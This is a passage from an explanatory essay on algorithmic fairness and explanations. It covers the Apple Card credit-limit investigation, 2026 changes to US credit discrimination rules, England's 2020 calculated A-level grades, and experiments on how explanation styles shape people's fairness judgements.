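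Comparing people with equal records is therefore a better test for disparate treatment than for disparate impact. A full test for disparate impact would start with the overall gap between women and men, then examine whether the bank needed the factors that caused it and could have used factors that produced a smaller gap. The department found that the bank had a programme to prevent disparate impact, but did not publish the overall gap or a comparison with other models.

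### Reasons for the regulator but not the customers

Goldman Sachs was able to explain the decisions of the algorithm that Hansson had called a "black box". For every person who had sent the department a complaint, the bank identified the factors behind the decision, such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments. The department found these factors lawful and the decisions apparently consistent with the bank's policy. However, customers had little insight into how the bank had set their terms, and the department thought better communication could have prevented some of their confusion.

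The department summarized federal law as requiring lenders to explain a refusal of credit, but not the amount or terms of credit they granted. By that summary, a woman given a twentieth of her husband's limit was not entitled to reasons. The summary omits that the federal rules also cover some refusals to raise a limit, so Jamie Hansson may have been entitled to reasons when the bank refused her an increase, though not when it set her original limit. The duty to explain applies whether a person or a computer makes the decision, whereas the European right to an explanation covers only automated decisions.

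The department also believed that reviewing credit terms more flexibly would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment". This remark is about procedural fairness, specifically the chance to have a decision reconsidered, rather than the quality of the explanation. It is the department's opinion, as nobody measured how fair customers thought the card was before and after the changes.

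Apple and Goldman Sachs later improved their explanations. The card's website began to describe the data the bank used and how people could improve their chances of approval. In June 2020 the companies also introduced Path to Apple Card, a programme that gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions, such as reducing card debt or paying overdue bills, and approved those who completed them. The instructions were a counterfactual explanation, because they told applicants what changes would lead to approval. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. But the programme was only for rejected applicants, so it did not help customers with surprisingly low limits.

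### Mistaken customers or too narrow a test

One interpretation is that the complainants were wrong about discrimination and mainly needed information. Many mistakenly believed that spouses who share their finances are legally entitled to equal credit terms. The department reviewed their records and found that the spouses typically had different credit scores and histories. If the bank had told a woman that her limit was low because the mortgage and most of the cards were in her husband's name, she would have had an explanation other than her sex.

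The tweets were also weak evidence of a pattern, because husbands with much higher limits than their wives had a reason to post and couples with equal limits did not. The regression covered nearly 400,000 applicants, whether or not they had complained, so it is much better evidence of how the bank treated women and men with similar records.

But a woman who learned that the mortgage counted only for her husband might still object, since she had helped to pay it. Lenders had some choice about what to treat as shared. They could count income that an applicant reasonably expected to have access to, and Apple Card applicants were asked for income from a spouse. A regression that takes the lender's factors as given cannot show whether those factors should also include a shared payment history for both spouses.

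The Hanssons' case is also hard to reconcile with the first interpretation. Jamie Hansson reportedly had the better credit score, and the bank raised her limit twentyfold within days. The bank may have been responding to bad publicity, but if the new limit was justified, the original one was far too low.

The evidence supports the department's conclusion that the bank did not deliberately give women lower limits. It is much weaker on Hansson's claim about outcomes, because the department did not publish the average limits for women and men. Reasons for individual decisions could not have settled that claim either, but they would have helped customers see whether their limits resulted from an error in their records, the bank's criteria or their sex.

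### US law in late 2026

Lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for most of the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, revised those rules in April 2026 but did not amend the section on refusal notices. Its official overview, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists these notices among the topics the rules cover. The overview also describes a separate May 2026 rule that ended the requirement for small-business lenders to report prices and reasons for refusals to the government. This rule does not change what lenders must tell applicants, but it leaves outsiders with less data for testing lenders' decisions.

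The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed protection against disparate impact from the federal rules, effective 21 July. A lender still breaks the rules if it deliberately uses a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for sex or race. But a customer who complained today, as Hansson did, about an unequal outcome without intent would no longer have a claim under the federal rules as written.

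The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and other characteristics but does not mention effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other laws, such as the Fair Housing Act, whose wording refers to the consequences of a policy. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, and many opponents thought disparate-impact claims were especially important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence.

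The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear such claims will consider race or sex to avoid unequal outcomes. This can happen if a lender sets a separate threshold for each group. However, a lender can instead look for factors that predict repayment equally well but produce a smaller gap between groups, then apply them to everyone in the same way.

Two lawsuits are challenging the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others filed the first in May. NFHA (2026) argues that the CFPB is contradicting fifty years of consistent interpretation. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in October (Rouzer, 2026).

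The change does not affect disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). The Fair Housing Act is of little use for a credit card complaint, so state law matters more here. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association shares the CFPB's worry and argues that the rule pushes lenders to take race into account.

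## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In August 2020, about 275,000 pupils in England received A-level grades from a statistical model. The exam regulator, Ofqual, published the model's workings the same day, whereas Apple Card customers had complained that they could not see the reasons for decisions. The public still rejected the grades, which were withdrawn after four days. A levels are the exams that most university applicants take at 18, with grades from A* down to E, and U for a fail. The government had cancelled the exams in March because of the pandemic and told Ofqual to award grades anyway, keeping the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years.

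### Rankings from teachers, grades from the school's past

For each subject, schools submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have got and ranked the pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers rank pupils more reliably than they predict grades. In earlier research, about half of their predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed in 2020 had predicted what each pupil could do on a good day. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using their grades would have been unfair to pupils with strict teachers. The model therefore used the rankings, and used teachers' grades only for small classes.

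For each subject at each school, the model predicted the share of pupils who would reach each grade or better. For grade $k$, the prediction was

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k).$$

$c_k$ is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in the previous three years. The other two shares come from national records of how A-level results relate to GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. $p_k$ is the share of those earlier pupils expected to reach the grade given their GCSE results, and $q_k$ is the same figure for this year's class. The difference between them raises the prediction for a stronger class and lowers it for a weaker one. The factor $r$ shrinks this adjustment when many pupils have no usable GCSE record. The exam boards then went down the school's ranking, assigning grades to match the predicted shares as closely as possible.

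Suppose Maya is one of 20 pupils taking physics at her school. In the previous three years, 60 pupils there took the subject and none got an A*. Those 60 pupils and Maya's 19 classmates all have GCSE results in the fifth-highest tenth nationally, while Maya's are in the top tenth. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*.

In Ofqual's illustration for one subject, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth. Having Maya in the class instead of another middling pupil therefore raises the predicted share of A*s by $(36.1-0.5)/20$, or 1.8 percentage points. If every pupil has a GCSE record, $r$ is 1 and the grades come out as follows:

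| Grade | Earlier pupils with this grade or better | Adjustment (points) | Prediction | Ranks that get the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A*** | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | none |
| **A** | 5% | +3.6 | 8.6% | 1–2 |
| **B** | 25% | +3.4 | 28.4% | 3–6 |
| **C** | 60% | +2.0 | 62.0% | 7–12 |
| **D** | 85% | +0.7 | 85.7% | 13–17 |
| **E** | 95% | +0.1 | 95.1% | 18–19 |
| **U** | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

In a class of 20, a prediction of 1.8% is about a third of a pupil. The model awards an A* only if the prediction is at least half a pupil, so Maya gets an A. Her GCSE results do help the pupil ranked second, who would otherwise have got a B. The pupil ranked last fails, whatever grade the teachers gave, because 3 of the 60 earlier pupils failed.

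Finally, the exam boards put pupils from all schools on one scale and moved the grade boundaries to produce the intended national totals. Maya is just below the A* boundary, so this step might still have given her an A*, but it used no further evidence about her.

### Small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by combining the number of pupils this year with the number in the earlier years:

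$$\bar n = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{n_{\text{now}}}+\dfrac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}}.$$

If the result was below 5, the boards used the teachers' grades. If it was above 15, they used only the model, and in between they used a weighted mixture. Maya's class, with 20 pupils now and 60 before, has a result of 30. A class of 8 with 24 earlier pupils has a result of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%. If Maya had been one of three pupils at a school with nine earlier ones, the result would have been 4.5 and she would have kept her A*.

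Ofqual expected this exception to favour small classes, because teachers' grades tend to be generous. It could have offset the effect on national totals by treating large classes more harshly, but decided against it. The exception therefore did not lower the grades of pupils in large classes, though they still had to compete for university places with pupils who kept their teachers' grades. The effect varied by subject. In Latin, 72% of the schools and colleges entering pupils kept their teachers' grades, compared with 9% in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin and by 0.4 in mathematics.

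### Why Ofqual chose this model

Ofqual and the exam boards compared eleven versions of three kinds of model, using data from 2019. According to its summary, Ofqual chose its model because it predicted grades most accurately and did so without systematically affecting groups with protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity. Ofqual also considered how consistently the four exam boards could apply each model and how easy it would be to explain to schools. After a public consultation, it made clear that ease of explanation mattered less than its other aims.

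Ofqual chose an interpretable model, since a teacher with the right tables could reproduce the prediction for a class by hand. Ofqual also checked whether the predictions were worse for schools with particular kinds of pupils. In GCSE English language, the model slightly underestimated results at schools with more girls. Each extra percentage point of girls lowered the predicted share of pupils at grade 4 or above by 0.08 percentage points relative to the actual share.

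Ofqual's tests overstated the model's accuracy. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their marks in the same exams it was trying to predict. With these rankings, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. George Constantinides, an engineer at Imperial College London, made this criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* (2020). Ofqual itself noted that its figures assumed correct rankings.

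### How many grades changed

Of 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7% matched the teacher's grade, 39.1% were lower and about 2% were higher. Most reductions were by a single grade, so Ofqual could report that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's.

That figure understates the effect on pupils, because one grade can decide a university place and small reductions add up across the three A levels most pupils take. According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), 10% of candidates had calculated grades that were three or more grades below their teachers'. This must be a total across subjects, because only 0.2% of individual A-level grades fell that far. About 25,000 individual grades, or 3.5%, fell by two or more.

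### Whether poorer pupils lost out

Nobody can calculate error rates for the 2020 grades, because the exams that would have revealed the errors never took place. Ofqual instead compared the grade gaps between groups with those of 2018 and 2019. The model was supposed only to avoid widening existing gaps, not to narrow them, so it was not meant to satisfy statistical parity.

Critics compared the calculated grades with the teachers' grades. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that the share of grades at C or above fell by 10.42 points for pupils of low socio-economic status and by 8.34 points for those of high status. Ofqual had sorted pupils into three groups using a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Combining these falls with Ofqual's results gives the following picture:

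| Share of grades at C or above | Low status | High status |
|---|---|---|
| **Exams in 2019** | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| **Teachers' grades in 2020** | 85.0% | 89.3% |
| **Calculated grades in 2020** | 74.6% | 81.0% |

The gap was nearly 8 points in 2019, about 4 in the teachers' grades and about 6 in the calculated grades. Ofqual could therefore correctly say that the gap had narrowed since 2019, and its critics could correctly say that the model had widened the gap in the teachers' grades. Which comparison is better depends on why the teachers' grades had a smaller gap. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) quotes Ofqual's explanation that richer pupils already had higher results, so teachers had less room to be generous to them. Some earlier research also found that teachers overpredict more for disadvantaged pupils. But if teachers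 had noticed real ability that exams usually miss, the model also removed the credit they gave for it.

The pattern also depends on the grade. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) shows that at A and A*, high-status pupils lost more than low-status pupils. The result is less favourable to the model when poverty is measured by eligibility for free school meals. The gap at A or above between ineligible and eligible pupils rose from 6.1 points in 2019 to 7.1 in 2020, although it had been 6.8 in 2018.

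Ofqual's later analyses supported its first conclusion. *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) found that the calculated grades matched earlier relationships between pupils' backgrounds and results more closely than the grades that replaced them, though the differences were small. The 2021 analysis again found no disadvantage for poorer pupils, pupils with special educational needs, or pupils who spoke another language at home. In both analyses, Ofqual was assessing its own model, and it used the gaps between groups in earlier years as the standard. Someone who thinks those gaps were unjust could accept Ofqual's figures and still consider the calculated grades unfair.

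The complaint about independent schools has stronger support. The share of their grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points, from 43.9% to 48.6%, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Tom Fincham Haines, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, blamed the exception for small classes in comments for the Science Media Centre. This is plausible, but Ofqual's figures by type of school do not separate the effect of class size from changes in who took the exams. Ofqual considered the differences normal, although in 2019 no type of school had gained more than 0.8 points. In relative terms, the share rose by about a tenth at both independent schools and comprehensives, and hardly at all at the colleges.

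### Rejection and reversal

Pupils received their grades on Thursday 13 August. By Monday the calculated grades plainly did not command public confidence, Ofqual later said, and it told the exam boards to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had earlier said that using teachers' assessments "degrades every single exam result", according to Tes (2020). In January 2021 he promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms".

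The appeals process had made some provision for pupils like Maya. *A-Levels 2020* (2020), by the higher education think tank HEPI, reports that Ofqual's appeals guidance of 6 August mentioned unusually able pupils at schools that expected a very different pattern of results. HEPI wanted a broader right to appeal against any grade a candidate believed unfair. The government also offered appeals based on mock exams, but EPI's *A level results 2020 analysis* (2020) pointed out that mocks varied greatly between schools.

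The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) reviewed what went wrong in all four UK nations. Their models differed, but all used schools' past results for at least some qualifications, and all four nations eventually reissued grades based on teachers' judgements. According to the review, gaps between groups did not widen, but the perception that poorer pupils had lost out was "a key cause" of the dissatisfaction.

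The review also criticizes how the regulators tested and explained their models. They did not publish the full method in advance, partly to avoid worrying pupils and influencing teachers' grades, and they did not fully communicate its uncertainty. When they tested public acceptance, they mostly asked about the process rather than its effect on individuals. In Ofqual's consultation, for example, 89% of respondents agreed with its aims and 54% agreed with giving more weight to statistical predictions than to teachers' grades, but they had not yet seen what this would do to any particular pupil.

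### An understandable reason and an acceptable one

A person understands the reason for a decision if they can follow how it came about, but to accept the reason, they must also agree that it should count. Maya can easily understand that she got an A because nobody at her school had got an A* in physics for three years. A simple counterfactual explanation is that if one of the 60 earlier pupils had got an A*, the predicted share of A*s would have been 3.4%, or about 0.7 of a pupil, and Maya would have got an A*.

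This explanation is accurate, and Maya could check it against her school's records. But it describes what other people did when she was still in the lower years, and nothing she did in physics could have changed it. In Long's example, the teacher could tell Filbert that he would have got the same grade in the other section. Ofqual could not tell Maya the same about another school, because at a school where a tenth of earlier pupils had got an A*, her GCSE results and first place in the ranking would have earned her one.

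Haines made this objection when he complained that pupils "had very little input into their grades". A blog post by LSE Politics and Policy (2020) objected to the inequality, arguing that a system that reproduces a school's historical disadvantage had "crossed the threshold of public acceptability". Both objectors understood that the model relied on past results, so a clearer account of the formula would not have answered their objections and might have helped more pupils make the same complaint.

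Ofqual used each school's record because it had no common exam with which to compare pupils at different schools, and accepting every teacher's grade would have rewarded pupils for having generous teachers. Past results can also be good evidence of how a class of 20 will do as a whole. But people expect a grade to reflect the pupil's own work, and a prediction can be accurate for the class while giving its best pupil a lower grade than she deserved.

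It is harder to show that this is why the public objected. On results day, YouGov's *How much sympathy do you have, if any at all, for A‑level* (2020) found that 74% of 4,949 adults had a great deal or a fair amount of sympathy for the pupils, but YouGov did not ask what they thought was wrong with the grades. In a Twitter poll by Tes, 65.9% of 1,225 respondents, mostly school staff, wanted Ofqual to drop the algorithm, but they had chosen to take part and Tes did not ask for their reasons either. The Sutton Trust's *A Level Results & University Access 2020* (2020) reports that university applicants surveyed in April were worried about grading before Ofqual had chosen a model.

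Other explanations are therefore possible. Almost two in five grades were below the teacher's, and Wang and colleagues had found that people judge an algorithm less fair when it decides against them. Many people may also have objected because they believed, wrongly by Ofqual's measure, that the model had widened the gap between rich and poor. The Office for Statistics Regulation says that exam boards use statistics to set grade boundaries every year, and that people trust this because it is familiar. A survey could have distinguished between these explanations by showing people the same reduced grade with different reasons for it, such as a poor mock exam or the school's past results.

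The reversal did not entirely remove the influence of schools' past results on pupils' grades. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff and found that some schools had given teachers earlier years' results as a starting point, and that others had adjusted teachers' grades to fit those results before submitting them. A strong pupil at one of these schools could still have lost a grade because of earlier pupils' results, but she would have had no published formula to show her this.

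## Experiments on how explanations change judgements of fairness

Experimenters describe the same decision to several groups of people, change only the explanation, and compare how fair each group thinks the decision was. The polls after the A-level results could not show which reasons people objected to, because nobody varied the reasons.

Researchers disagree about how a good explanation should affect these ratings. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, sorted statements from 175 articles into seven typical claims. One is that explanations improve people's perceptions of fairness, and another is that explanations inform people's judgement of it. The two claims are compatible if the system is fair, but they conflict if it is biased, because a person who learns how a bank's biased model works should rate it as less fair. An experiment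 in which explanations raise ratings therefore does not show whether they make the ratings more accurate.

### Four styles of explanation

Binns and colleagues wrote short stories in which a computer refuses someone a loan or a promotion, denies a driver the cheapest insurance, moves a passenger off an overbooked flight, or freezes a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. Some readers got no explanation, while others got a list of input influences, a counterfactual explanation, a similar earlier case or demographic statistics. The readers then rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they understood the process, that the factors were appropriate, that the process was fair and that the person deserved the result.

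The researchers first asked 19 people in a British city to talk through 15 cases each. The participants had strong opinions about the explanations. One approved of a bank that rejected an applicant but told him what would have changed the decision. The same participant objected to an explanation that cited a similar earlier case, because one person's poor performance did not mean that another would perform badly. Another participant said that demographic statistics gave "no information you can do anything with". Almost everyone judged the airline cases very unfair, so the researchers left them out of the later experiments.

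Two online experiments followed. In one, 325 people were split into five groups of 65, and each group read 12 cases that all had the same style of explanation, or none. The style made little difference, significantly affecting only ratings of whether the factors were appropriate and, for loans only, whether the process was fair (p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). In the other experiment, 65 people read about one person whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. Here the style affected ratings of the process and the factors for both loans and insurance, and for loans it also affected whether people thought the applicant deserved the result. Explanations that cited a similar earlier case received the lowest ratings, most consistently in comparison with counterfactual explanations.

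Judging by the published statistics, explanation style accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings of the loan process when people compared four styles, and about 3% when each person saw only one. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same style get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of the case. Most applicants get one letter from one bank, so the 3% figure is probably the better guide for them. A borrower who applies to several banks is more like the participants who compared styles. The published tests compare the four styles only with one another, so they do not show whether any explanation was better than none.

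People who said they understood a process tended to rate it as fairer, but the correlation was only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Judging the process fair was more strongly correlated, at 0.69, with judging the result deserved. This fits the A-level case, in which a pupil could understand exactly how her school's record had lowered her grade and still object.

### More information about a refused loan

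Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied the amount of explanation rather than the style. They trained a model on 70% of a set of 480 home loan applications, then picked applicants whom the model had refused from the other 30%. Their 397 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, had an average age of about 26, and nearly half were students. Everyone read that a company had turned down a loan application. One group learned nothing else. A second group also saw the eleven factors the model used and the applicant's details, and a third saw those plus a ranking of the factors by importance, with credit history first and gender last. The fourth group saw all of this and three counterfactuals, each giving one change that would have led to approval.

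| Information about the refusal | Informational fairness (1 to 5) | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| **Factors** | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| **Factors and ranking** | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| **Factors, ranking and counterfactuals** | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Ratings of informational fairness rose by almost a point from the first group to the last, or about 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect. The list of factors alone made no significant difference, but the ranking and the counterfactuals each did. When Eric Loomis challenged his COMPAS score, he was in roughly the same position as the second group, because he could see his answers but not how much each one counted.

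Trustworthiness rose only about half as much, and no single addition raised it significantly. One reason may be that more information gave people more to object to. Some participants took the presence of gender in the ranking as a sign of bad intent, while others were reassured that it came last. One thought it odd that the length of the loan ranked so low when changing it would have secured approval. Both statements can be true, because the ranking describes the model's predictions in general and the counterfactual describes one applicant. But a bank that sends both without explaining the difference may seem to contradict itself.

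The main result is less surprising than the size of the effect suggests, because participants rated whether the information was adequate, and those who had received more of it gave higher ratings. The researchers did not ask them whether the refusal itself was fair. They also told every group except the first that an automated system had made the decision, which makes the first comparison imperfect.

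### Explanations, human oversight and appeals

A bank can do other things for a refused applicant besides explaining. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared explanations with two of them, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan for either a house or a holiday. Everyone saw a list of the information Kim had given the bank. The rest of the story varied at random:

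- about half the participants also read how much each item had counted and what changes would have led to approval;
- about half read that a bank employee checks the decisions about which the model is least confident;
- about a third read that Kim could not contest the decision, a third that Kim could object and send more information, and a third that Kim could have a person decide the case afresh.

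With the two kinds of loan, this made 24 versions of the story. The researchers published their hypotheses in advance, and because they were testing eleven of them, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0045.

Explanations strongly raised ratings of informational fairness, accounting for 22% of the variation that the other factors in the design left unexplained. The right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% by the same measure. The two forms of appeal did not differ significantly. The effects of explanations and of the right to contest were about the same for the house and the holiday.

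Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (p = 0.95). A high p-value can mean that an experiment was too small to detect an effect, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one, which by convention is moderate evidence of no effect.

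This seems to conflict with the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, in which most people usually preferred a human judge to a model. But the employee in Kim's story reviewed only uncertain cases, and participants may have assumed that nobody had reviewed Kim's case. In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already had some. Others thought an algorithm removed human prejudice, and oversight slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. The lower ratings come from an unplanned analysis, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

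Participants also rated how fair the decision was overall. Procedural fairness predicted this rating much better than informational fairness (regression coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). A bank might therefore gain more from a good appeals process than from a better letter. The New York regulator made a similar guess about the Apple Card when it recommended more flexible reviews of credit terms. However, the coefficients are based on correlations between answers from the same participants, and someone who thinks a decision is fair may rate everything about it highly. The planned tests did not examine whether explanations or appeals directly raised the overall rating.

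The average also makes appeals look more effective than they were. Appeals had by far their largest effect on whether participants thought the decision could be corrected, a question close to asking whether an appeal exists. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's chance to express views at −1.84 without an appeal. With an appeal, the average ratings were still negative, at −0.81 and −0.65.

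All these stories end in a refusal, so they cannot show how much explanations matter compared with the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five styles of explanation, including one that cited the findings of an audit. Explanations generally improved people's understanding, but fairness ratings depended more on whether the result was favourable than on the style of explanation.

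### When ratings should rise and when they should fall

*Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* (Schoeffer and Kuehl, 2021) proposes that an explanation is effective if it makes people rate a system as fairer when, and only when, the system is fair. If the system is unfair, the explanation should reveal this and lower the ratings. This standard is stricter than that of an institution that wants fewer complaints, which may be satisfied with any explanation that raises ratings.

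Suppose people rate the fairness of two loan systems, one fair and one biased, and give both a 4 out of 7 when they get no explanation. One style of explanation raises both ratings to 5. Another raises the fair system's rating to 5 and lowers the biased system's to 3. The first style would look better in an experiment that averaged the ratings, but only the second meets the standard, because it helps people see which system to object to.

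To test a style of explanation, experimenters need a fair system, an unfair one and a group that gets no explanation. Schoeffer and Kuehl proposed building one loan model that approves women and men at the same rate and another that decides mostly by gender. They published this design before running the experiment, so their paper has no results.

The standard only works if someone has already settled which system is fair, and the impossibility proofs make that difficult. COMPAS came close to predictive parity but fell far short of equalized odds. If an explanation of COMPAS led people to rate it as fairer, that change would be appropriate by the first criterion and inappropriate by the second. To address this, Schoeffer and Kuehl plan to use several criteria and to check that participants would be troubled if a system violated the one being tested. The standard then measures whether an explanation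 helps people apply their own idea of fairness, which is useful to know even if their idea is wrong.

Unfairness can also be much harder to spot than it is in a model that decides mostly by gender. A post-hoc explanation can make a biased model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that methods without access to a model's workings cannot reliably certify its fairness.

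### Race in a model of reoffending

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with a similar design. The researchers trained two models on the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected about COMPAS. Both predicted reoffending from race, age, charge severity, earlier convictions and juvenile convictions. The first model counted being Black towards a prediction of reoffending. For the second, the researchers adjusted the data before training, which reduced the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036, close to zero. Both models were about 67% accurate.

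The researchers recruited 160 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one model, one style of explanation and six defendants, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the software had made each prediction fairly. For two of the six defendants, changing only their race would have changed the first model's prediction. One example defendant was Iliana, a Black woman under 30 with a minor charge and a juvenile record, whom the first model expected to reoffend. The four styles gave workers different information about her:

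| Style | Information about Iliana's case |
|---|---|
| **Counterfactual** | If she had been white, the model would have predicted that she would not reoffend |
| **Similar earlier cases** | Of 10 people with identical records, 6 reoffended |
| **Input influence** | Being Black counts a little towards reoffending, and being under 30 counts much more |
| **Demographic** | 55% of Black people and 40% of white people in the data reoffended |

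Only the counterfactual directly shows that Iliana's race decided her prediction, so it is better suited to exposing a problem with one case. The list of influences shows that the model uses race for everyone, which makes it better suited to exposing a problem with the whole model. To tell from the list whether race decided Iliana's prediction, a reader would have to add up the other factors.

On average, workers rated the first model as less fair than the adjusted one (p = 0.03), and they gave much lower ratings to predictions that depended on race (p < 0.001). The gap between those predictions and the others was larger with counterfactuals and similar cases than with the other two explanation styles, but the overall test of this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

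Dodge and colleagues had also expected counterfactuals to work best for the unadjusted model. Their first test showed no significant effect (p = 0.66). The effect became significant (p = 0.03) only after they accounted for whether each worker thought it acceptable to use race in predicting crime. About a third of the workers considered it fair or were neutral, and they did not rate the unadjusted model as less fair than the adjusted one. A counterfactual can show people that race changed a prediction, but they will object only if they already think race should not count. Because the researchers added workers' opinions to the analysis after the first test had failed, another experiment would need to confirm this result.

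The cases that depended on race were also all close to the model's threshold, and the first model's average confidence in them was only 52%. A worker who read that 6 out of 10 similar people had reoffended may have objected to such a weak basis for a prediction rather than to the use of race. Every worker received some explanation, so the experiment can show which styles exposed a problem better but not whether people would have made worse judgements without one. It also did not test whether explanations reveal unequal error rates, which nobody could work out from six defendants without knowing who later reoffended.

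### Overriding a biased recommendation

Officials can often overrule a model, and many people hope that explanations will help them catch its mistakes. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with short biographies. Participants had an incentive to judge correctly whether each person was a professor or a teacher. A model recommended an answer, and its mistakes followed stereotypes, such as labelling male teachers as professors.

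One group saw no explanation. A second saw the biography with the most influential words highlighted, which were gendered. A third saw highlighted words that were relevant to the job. The highlights came from two models that the researchers had built to give identical recommendations, so any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

Neither explanation made participants more accurate or better at overriding wrong recommendations while keeping right ones. But the explanations changed which recommendations they overrode. People who saw gendered words went against the stereotype more often, for example by classifying more women as professors, whether or not the model had been right. This narrowed the gaps in error rates between women and men. People who saw job-related words followed the stereotype more, and the gaps grew. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University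 of Texas article about the experiment, reports a difference in overrides of 4.5 percentage points between these two groups.

Error gaps can shrink without anyone spotting an error. Suppose a model assesses 200 women and 200 men, half of them professors and half teachers. A suspicious official then overrides a fifth of its "teacher" recommendations for women, chosen at random:

| | Women, model alone | Women, after overrides | Men |
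|---|---|---|---|
| **Professors classified as teachers** | 30 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| **Teachers classified as professors** | 10 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The official has corrected 6 mistakes and made 18 new ones, but the decisions are closer to equalized odds because the two gaps between women and men have fallen from 20 points each to 14 and 2. In the real experiment, accuracy did not change significantly, and the improvement in error rates likewise came from redistributing mistakes rather than correcting them.

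Participants also thought the model that highlighted gendered words was less fair, and people who gave lower fairness ratings overrode more recommendations. But the two models were equally unfair by equalized odds, because they made the same mistakes about the same people. Participants were reacting to the visible use of gender. Someone who thinks a model should never use gendered words could consider that reaction appropriate, but someone who cares about unequal errors would have learned nothing from the highlights, and the job-related words would have falsely reassured them.

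Bias is harder to see when it works through a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected one, as a postcode can for race. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias through a proxy. The explanations also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases.

These results count against the claim that explanations make systems fair, the broadest claim reviewed in the survey by Deck and colleagues. Deck and colleagues object that writers who make this claim often don't specify which kind of fairness they mean or who benefits. Analysts can check error rates without any explanation of the model, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. People can also understand a system completely and still think it unfair. The experiments better support a narrower claim, that an explanation can alert people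 to a factor they reject if it names that factor.

### Imagined refusals and paid readers

In nearly all of these experiments, people judged decisions about someone else, so they could not lose a loan, go to prison or ask for a review. Wang and colleagues made workers believe that an algorithm had passed or failed them, and found that whether they passed or failed changed their fairness ratings more than the algorithm's error rates did. An applicant who has just lost a house may therefore care less about the style of an explanation than someone reading about another person's case.

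People may also pay less attention to explanations in practice than they did in the experiments. When Binns and colleagues tested their materials, people mostly ignored the explanations until the researchers put them in dialog boxes. A bank's customers might not read a paragraph at the end of a standard letter. But someone who has really been refused has more reason to read closely than someone earning a few dollars for a survey, so explanations could also have a larger effect in practice.

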